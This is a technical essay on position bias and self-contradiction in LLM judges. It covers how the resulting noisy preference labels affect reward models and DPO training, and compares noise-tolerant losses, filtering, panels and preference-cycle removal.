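If a developer could tell in advance which pairs will flip, most pairs would need only one call. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict flips from the judge's internal state. A language model represents text as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the verdict and trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, to estimate the probability that the winner would change after a swap. They used the swapped call only to determine which pairs had flipped.

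Each probe's score is the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen flipping pair than to a non-flipping one, where 0.5 is guessing. On JudgeBench, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3-8B, 0.76 for Qwen3-4B, 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B. A baseline scored 0.06–0.11 lower using more obvious clues: the judge's stated confidence, the logit gap between the two verdicts, the difference in answer length and the chosen answer. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.69–0.85 on MT-Bench.

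So the internal state contains information about position effects that the visible output lacks. It is not yet known whether this saves money, because Shaik and colleagues did not choose a risk threshold or count the calls it would save. Even a perfect probe could save only the second call. With Llama, the probe would rank more than a third of such comparisons the wrong way round. The method requires the model's weights, so customers of a hosted judge cannot use it.

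### Panels, stronger judges and people

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. The calculation is the same as for repeated votes, but here it measures correctness. But real judges share errors. In Ding's exam data, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option about twice as often as chance would predict. Judges that see every pair in the same order can also share a position bias, so each judge should see both orders, which means six calls per pair for a panel of three.

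The measured gains from panels are modest. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the score distributions of several judges and learns how much weight to give each judge on each example. Across 16 test settings, its rank correlation averaged 0.039 higher than that of the strongest single judge, and it was higher in 12 of the 16. The best way to combine the judges depended on the task and the judges in the panel, so a developer needs validation data to choose a method.

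With a panel of judges at temperature zero, you can vary the prompt instead of repeating it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses five open judges under six conditions, including an order swap and stricter instructions, for 30 judgments per item. This is reasonable for an audit, but labelling a whole dataset this way would take a lot of compute.

In escalation, the developer calls the cheap judge once in each order, accepts the verdict when the two calls agree, and sends only the conflicts to a stronger judge or a person. If a person resolves the conflicts and is always right, the test judge's 100 pairs yield 100 labels with 20 errors, compared with 80 labels and the same 20 errors under swap-and-keep.

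*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) mentions an early form of this, in which people adjust a judge's verdict where necessary. It estimates that a model evaluation costs about $0.05, one fifteenth as much as a human one. At those prices, calling the model twice on every pair and having a person label a fifth of them would cost about $0.25 per pair, a third of the price of using human labels for every pair. Model prices have changed since 2023, but human labels will usually make up most of the cost.

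If people review only the pairs on which the judge contradicted itself, they miss the pairs on which it chose the wrong response in both orders. They should therefore also review a random sample of the pairs on which the judge was consistent. People may also disagree most about the conflicting pairs, so one human verdict does not always settle them. A stronger judge must also be run in both orders, and it may be less accurate on the conflicting pairs than its average accuracy suggests.

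### Estimating the order effect and calibrating to people

Like BayesJudge, DIAL fits one position bias b for each judge. It fits a score for every item under comparison instead of a separate preference for each pair. In the experiments, the items are the models that wrote the answers. When model i's answer comes first, the log odds that the judge prefers it to model j's are s_i − s_j + b, where s_i and s_j are the models' scores.

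The bias can be estimated even if the judge sees each pair in only one order. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the first-named model always stands first. The three log odds add up to

(s_A − s_B + b) + (s_B − s_C + b) + (s_C − s_A + b) = 3b

The scores cancel, leaving only the order effect. With enough such cycles, one call per pair is enough. If a fixed ranking of the models determined which came first in every comparison, the effect of a strong model could be impossible to distinguish from the effect of a favourable slot.

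After removing the order effects, DIAL identifies what the judges' preferences have in common and adjusts this to a small set of human comparisons. A tuning rule sets how much weight the judges get, and gives the human labels more weight if the judges' consensus predicts the human choices badly.

Cai and colleagues tested this with 21 judges and more than 410,000 judgments on three sets of human preferences. When they put only 5% of comparisons in the swapped order, a method that pooled all verdicts and ignored order became much less accurate, while DIAL stayed stable. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking from human votes alone could not always produce finite scores with fewer than 800 comparisons, but DIAL already agreed well with held-out human rankings with fewer comparisons than that.

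DIAL estimates how good each model is overall, but a preference label records which of two particular answers is better, and a weaker model sometimes writes the better one. DIAL also uses a single b per judge, so opposite biases can cancel, as in BayesJudge. On one of Vardasbi and colleagues' DPO datasets, a model leaned towards the first slot on 30% of pairs and towards the second on 33%, so DIAL would correct almost none of this bias.

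### Training the judge to be consistent

A developer can also train a judge to contradict itself less, rather than repair its verdicts afterwards. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *FairJudge*, training Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages. They first trained the model on worked judgments with explicit criteria. They then used DPO on pairs of judgments, where the preferred judgment stayed the same when answer order, length or formatting changed and the rejected one changed with them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model when the scores it gave each answer separately favoured the same answer as its direct comparison.

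Agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test set rose from 69.6% for the original model to 76.8%. On the researchers' own benchmark, the share of cases in which scores and comparisons agreed rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so they still contradicted each other in more than a third of cases. This figure doesn't measure whether the verdict changes when the answers switch order, so a developer would still need a swap test before relying on one call per pair.

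Training takes a lot of work up front but little for each later label. It is also the only scheme here that changes the judge, so it could correct verdicts that were wrong in both orders. It could also make some of those wrong verdicts more stable, since a consistency reward does not depend on which answer is right. Yang and colleagues started from labels made by other models, and those labels may contain errors.

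### Cost, pairs kept and remaining error

The table compares the schemes on 100 pairs, using the test judge with a 30% error rate and a 20% swap flip rate. The figures for averaging and adaptive repetition assume that each method settles conflicts correctly two times in three, as Llama-3.1-8B's RewardBench results suggest. The last two rows have no comparable figure for this judge.

| Scheme | Calls per pair | Labels kept | Wrong labels |
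|---|---|---|---|
| One call in random order | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| Five votes in one order | 5 | 100 | 30 if the judge is deterministic |
| Swap-and-keep | 2 | 80 | 20 (25% of those kept) |
| Conflict counts as a tie | 2 | 80, plus 20 ties | 20, plus any false ties |
| Averaging the two orders' probabilities | 2 | 100 | about 27 |
| Adaptive repetition | about 2.4–9.4 on average, at most 24 | 100, minus deadlocks | about 27 if no pair deadlocks |
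| Perfect flip prediction | 1 | 80 | 20 (25% of those kept) |
| Conflicts go to a person who is always right | 2, plus 20 human verdicts in all | 100 | 20 |
| Panel of three, both orders | 6 | depends on the voting rule | depends on how many errors the judges share |
| Judge trained for consistency | 1 after training | 100 | depends on the training labels |

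## What inconsistent labels do to the model trained on them

Every scheme in the table above leaves some wrong labels in the training data. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors share a pattern the trained model can learn.

### Random errors and errors with a direction

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers, each with one from model M and one from model N, and each model wrote the better answer in half of the pairs. The judge picks the better answer in 8,000 pairs and whichever answer comes first in the other 2,000.

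If the developer randomises the order, the first slot holds the better answer in about half of those 2,000 pairs. That gives 9,000 right labels and 1,000 wrong ones, a flip share e of 10%. Each wrong label cancels a right one, so the average preference signal shrinks to

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

of its clean value, or 0.8. M and N still win about 5,000 pairs each.

If M's answer always comes first, M wins all 2,000 pairs decided by position. 1,000 labels are still wrong, but they now all favour M, which wins 6,000 pairs to N's 4,000. A reward model can fit these labels better by giving a bonus to features that identify an answer as M's, such as a stock opening. If the answer's source were the only information available to it, the Bradley–Terry bonus would be ln(6,000/4,000), or about 0.41. With DPO, the trained model starts to write more like M.

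More data helps only against the random errors. When the answers are close in quality and a share e of the labels is flipped, each label carries about (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one, so the 10,000 randomised labels are worth about 6,400 clean ones. With a fixed order, more labels make the preference for M more certain. Rankings have the same problem. In Cai and colleagues' tests, ranking methods that ignored answer order got worse as the researchers added artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time.

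### Training on deliberately flipped labels

Researchers measure the damage by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a known share of pairs and training on the result. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) did this with reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters, using about 161,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved with 16% of pairs swapped for the small model and 33% for the large one. Under the 1 − 2e formula, it would halve at 25%.

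Accuracy on clean test pairs fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were flipped, because random flips shrink the differences between scores without reversing them. An answer that should win 90% of its comparisons still wins 82% at that flip rate. A developer who monitors only accuracy would therefore miss most of the damage. The correlation between scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped, perhaps because length is an easy cue to learn when the quality signal is weak.

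Wu then tested how well the reward models choose between answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unflipped labels scored the selected answers. With 50% of the labels flipped, the selections were no better than random, yet the reward model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of answers per prompt increased. A rising reward during training is therefore not evidence that the labels were good.

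*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline. Its reward model scored 0.843 on RewardBench with the original labels, 0.804 with a quarter of them replaced at random, and 0.757 with half replaced. A random replacement is often right by chance, so this is equivalent to flipping roughly 12% and 25% of the labels.

The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, much of the signal survived, but reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. Wu reversed every one of those close pairs, which teaches the model the opposite preference, so the result does not rule out that random errors on close pairs do little harm. A judge that decides close pairs by position gets about half of them right when the responses are in random order, and its right and wrong labels mostly cancel out. Wu's result therefore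 gives more reason to worry about judges that are consistently wrong on close pairs than about judges that contradict themselves.

In *When Human Preferences Flip* (AAAI 2026), Xu, Ye and colleagues tested DPO with label flips that depended on features of the answers, including their length. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on the HH Golden dataset and compared its answers with those of the same model before DPO. The trained model won 87% of comparisons with the original labels, but only 34% when 10% of the labels were flipped. Its accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers fell much less, from 99% to 94%. On UltraFeedback, a large set of answers scored by GPT-4, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the win rate only from 67% to 60%. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO is more fragile on HH Golden because that dataset's preferred and rejected answers come from clearly different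 distributions.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

The simplest noise-tolerant version of DPO, called cDPO, trains the model to give the labelled answer a probability of 1 − e of being better, instead of 1. With e = 0.1, cDPO stops raising that probability at 90%.

Another version, robust DPO or rDPO, corrects the average loss. Let L be the DPO loss for the correct label and L′ the loss for the reversed one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss, for a label taken at face value, as

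[(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

A share e of the labels are reversed, which swaps L and L′. The average of the numerator over right and reversed labels is therefore

(1 − e)[(1 − e)L − eL′] + e[(1 − e)L′ − eL] = (1 − 2e)L

Dividing by 1 − 2e recovers the clean loss. As e approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero and the labels contain less and less information about the true preferences. The correction works only on average, so it still pushes the model towards each wrong label, and slightly harder than ordinary DPO would.

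Both losses use one flip rate for the whole dataset, but a judge is much more likely to contradict itself on some pairs than on others. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own flip probability ε. If the model thinks the labelled answer is better with probability p, the chance of seeing that label is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

and training makes the observed labels as probable as possible. For example, if the model gives the labelled answer only a 20% chance of being better, ordinary DPO pushes towards the label with a weight of 0.8. FA-DPO uses 0.63 if ε is 0.05 and 0.17 if ε is 0.3. At ε = 0.5 it ignores the pair, and above that it trains on the reversed label. It estimates ε by logistic regression from the answers' lengths, their perplexity and the model's own preference, alternating between updates to this estimate and to the language model.

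The table shows how often Pythia-1B trained on HH Golden beat its starting version. ROPO, another published method, combines a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87% | 34% | 30% | 27% |
| cDPO | 88% | 57% | 62% | 49% |
| rDPO | 77% | 83% | 54% | 54% |
| ROPO | 71% | 81% | 54% | 49% |
| FA-DPO | 89% | 89% | 83% | 79% |

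FA-DPO also helped a larger model, Mistral-7B. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, it won 59% of comparisons, against 35% for ordinary DPO. But the test favoured the method, because the researchers simulated the flips with the same kind of logistic formula that FA-DPO fits. A real judge's flips may depend on things that length doesn't capture. A developer who has run the judge in both orders could add a feature for whether the two verdicts agreed, although Xu and colleagues did not try this.

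*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also corrects labels one by one, but allows for ties. It compares the model's current preference on a pair with its recent average. If the model's preference strongly agrees with the label, training follows the label, and if it strongly disagrees, training reverses the label. In between, the loss discourages any strong preference. With 30% of labels randomly flipped, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way won 62% of comparisons against one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. The closest competitor, ROPO, won 57%, but with only 80 test questions, chance could explain the difference.

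The test of PLC-DPO with ties is closer to a judge having to pick a winner between equally good answers. The test replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores, and PLC-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

PLC-DPO's weakness is that it uses the model being trained to identify which labels are likely wrong. When the researchers flipped 5% of the labels, the method still put 27% of its weight on reversing labels. Some of that weight may have corrected errors already in the data, but the method may also have reversed correct labels. If the model shares a bias with the judge, the method will treat the biased labels as correct.

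*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) avoids estimating noise altogether. It reports better accuracy than dedicated noise-tolerant methods under both random and length-dependent flips.

Nobody knows the true flip rate, which is also a problem for methods that need one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used error-detection software to estimate that 6% of UltraFeedback's labels are wrong. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a separate reward model disagreed with 20–30% of them. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Many of the experiments above treat this dataset's labels as clean before adding flips, so their true error rates are higher than the ones they report.

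### Does removing doubtful labels help?

Djuhera and colleagues filtered five public datasets by removing the pairs on which their reward model scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each dataset with and without the filter. The average score over 14 benchmarks was higher with the filter in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

The experiment did not include a control that removed the same number of pairs at random. The filtered sets were smaller than the originals, so extra data can't explain the gain, and a random cut of the same size probably wouldn't have helped. But a second model adds outside information and can catch errors that the original judge would repeat in both orders, so this result is weak evidence on whether filtering by a judge's agreement with itself would help.

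The filter also failed when used alone to build a new dataset from all five sources. Llama scored 51.7 when trained on that dataset, against 54.0 for the best original dataset. Selecting for prompt quality and high reward as well produced a dataset that narrowly beat the best original, and restoring a better balance of tasks widened the lead.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) offers similar evidence for human labels. It estimated how attentive each annotator was, and DPO worked better on labels from the most attentive 80% than on labels from all annotators.

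*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* tests a filter that keeps only pairs for which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. The filter kept 307 of 382 pairs of short Chinese essays written by a 0.6-billion-parameter model. After DPO on 89 of those pairs, the model won 18 of 24 comparisons with its earlier version, lost two and tied four, a win rate of 83% if ties count as half a win.

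The same judge model, GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the training pairs and scored the result. The win rate therefore shows that the model learned this judge's preferences, which may differ from people's. The rate of repeated phrases, an objective measure, did fall from 11% to zero. No version was trained on unfiltered labels, so the study can't show that the filter helped.

A swap test can't filter out a judge's preference for short answers, because swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths. The judge preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs that the filter kept. When the researcher trained the model on 240 pairs, its median output shrank to 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. Adding a loss term that rewards the model for reproducing the preferred essays made the outputs longer again, and the win rate was then 77%.

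None of these studies compares filtered and unfiltered labels in datasets of equal size, and unfiltered labels could do better in a comparison that used the same number of judge calls. With 20,000 calls, the judge from the 10,000-pair example could label 20,000 pairs once each, in random order. On close pairs, those labels would be about as useful as 12,800 clean ones. Alternatively, it could judge 10,000 pairs in both orders and keep 8,000 correct labels. By this calculation, single calls are more useful whenever position decides fewer than half of the pairs. The calculation assumes that there are plenty of unlabelled pairs and that errors have no pattern. It can fail badly when errors do have a pattern, as DPO's sharp losses on HH Golden show.

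### Preference cycles

A judge can also contradict itself across pairs, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. If the three labels carry equal weight, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Taming the Judge*) measured how often LLM judges produced preference cycles when comparing sets of four answers from RewardBench 2. On average, 4.9% of the sets contained a cycle, and the rate for the worst judge was 6.7%. If the judges had chosen at random for every pair, 62.5% of the sets would have contained one.

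Cycles become harder to avoid as the number of answers grows, because the number of possible groups of three rises from 4 with four answers to 120 with ten. Gupta and Kumar found in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* that average violation rates were only 0.8–4.1% when judges compared news summaries, but between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one three-way cycle.

Liu and colleagues removed preference cycles during reinforcement learning. The model in training wrote several answers to each prompt, and a judge compared every pair. Their method discarded the fewest verdicts needed to break all the cycles, then rewarded each answer with its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts. On Arena-Hard, Qwen3-14B scored 52.7 with this method and 51.2 with plain win rates. Breaking the cycles at random gave 51.6, and reversing the conflicting verdicts instead of discarding them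 gave 51.0.

The random control shows that the choice of verdicts mattered more than removing cycles. But the differences are small, and each score is the highest from any point in two training runs, which makes chance differences more likely. On a writing benchmark, the smaller Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with the method than with plain win rates. There can also be more than one smallest set of verdicts to discard. In a three-way cycle, discarding any one of the three verdicts breaks the cycle, and each choice puts a different answer on top.

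A low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate. Across four versions of the judge's prompt, the most accurate version had the highest cycle rate (85.7% accuracy, 6.7% cycles), and the least accurate had the lowest (76.8% accuracy, 2.3% cycles). A judge that always preferred the longer answer could produce a cycle only if answers were equal in length.

### One account of a training run that went wrong

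In *LLM-as-judge variance broke our DPO training signal for 3 weeks*, Chen blames judge flips for a failed training run at a company that builds office agents. The post is an unaudited case report and promotes a commercial product. The team used GPT-4o-mini to label pairs for DPO on Qwen2.5-32B. The reward on held-out data rose from 0.62 to 0.71, but tool-use accuracy in real tasks fell 4 points below the pre-DPO model's.

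Chen repeated identical calls at temperature zero and found a median disagreement of 19% over 200 pairs. Yagubyan measured a mean flip rate of 2.8% for the same judge model at that setting. Some of the gap may be because Chen's pairs were long, ambiguous agent records and the judge had a six-part rubric. Nobody has reproduced the 19% figure.

The team switched to three stronger judges, took a majority vote, varied the order of the answers and rewrote the rubric twice. Accuracy rose to 2.1 points above the original baseline, but there is no way to tell which of these changes helped. According to the post, the new rule dropped 18% of pairs because the judges were split. Three judges choosing between two answers always produce a majority, so some verdicts must have been ties or missing.

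Repeat noise alone also doesn't fully explain the result. Random flips should weaken the training signal, but a model that ends up worse than it started has probably learned something wrong. A fixed answer order or a rubric that rewarded the wrong things could have caused that. Chen seems to recognise this when saying the model learned "the judge's quirks".

### What filtering removes

Filtering by self-agreement shifts the training data toward easy comparisons, especially when the judge is weak. At the consistency rates Brocai and Becker measured on school texts, keeping only the pairs on which GPT-5.4-mini was consistent would shrink the closest quarter of pairs to 21% of the data. With Gemma-3-4B, a weaker judge, the closest quarter would shrink to 10%, and the widest quarter, which holds the easiest comparisons, would grow to 52%.

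Discarding inconsistent labels may do little harm if the model still has obvious faults to correct. Brocai and Becker argue that pairs close in quality account for much of the judges' disagreement with people and much of their self-contradiction, so many of the discarded labels were doubtful anyway. The Olmo 3 developers also found that DPO worked best with a wide gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses.

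Filtering out inconsistent pairs hurts training more when the model is already good and most of its answers differ only slightly, because the model then mostly learns from the remaining easy pairs to avoid mistakes it rarely makes. Cho and colleagues object that filtering throws away usable information, since a label known to be reversed is as informative as a correct one. That argument is weaker for swap conflicts, because the two verdicts alone don't show which one was right.

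A filter can also remove whole kinds of tasks. Djuhera and colleagues first used a combined filter that selected for prompt quality and high reward as well as agreement. It cut the share of information-seeking prompts by 20 percentage points and of reasoning prompts by 13. The model trained on the filtered data was worse at following instructions and writing code than one trained on the best original dataset. When they put back about 20,000 pairs, including 3,000 with prompts of only average quality, Llama's average score rose from 54.2 to 56.0.

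A swap filter can keep close pairs that the judge decided by something other than quality. Suppose a judge decides 6,000 of 10,000 pairs by quality, 2,000 by position and 2,000 by length. The filter removes the pairs decided by position but keeps all those decided by length, so the share decided by length rises from 20% to 25%.
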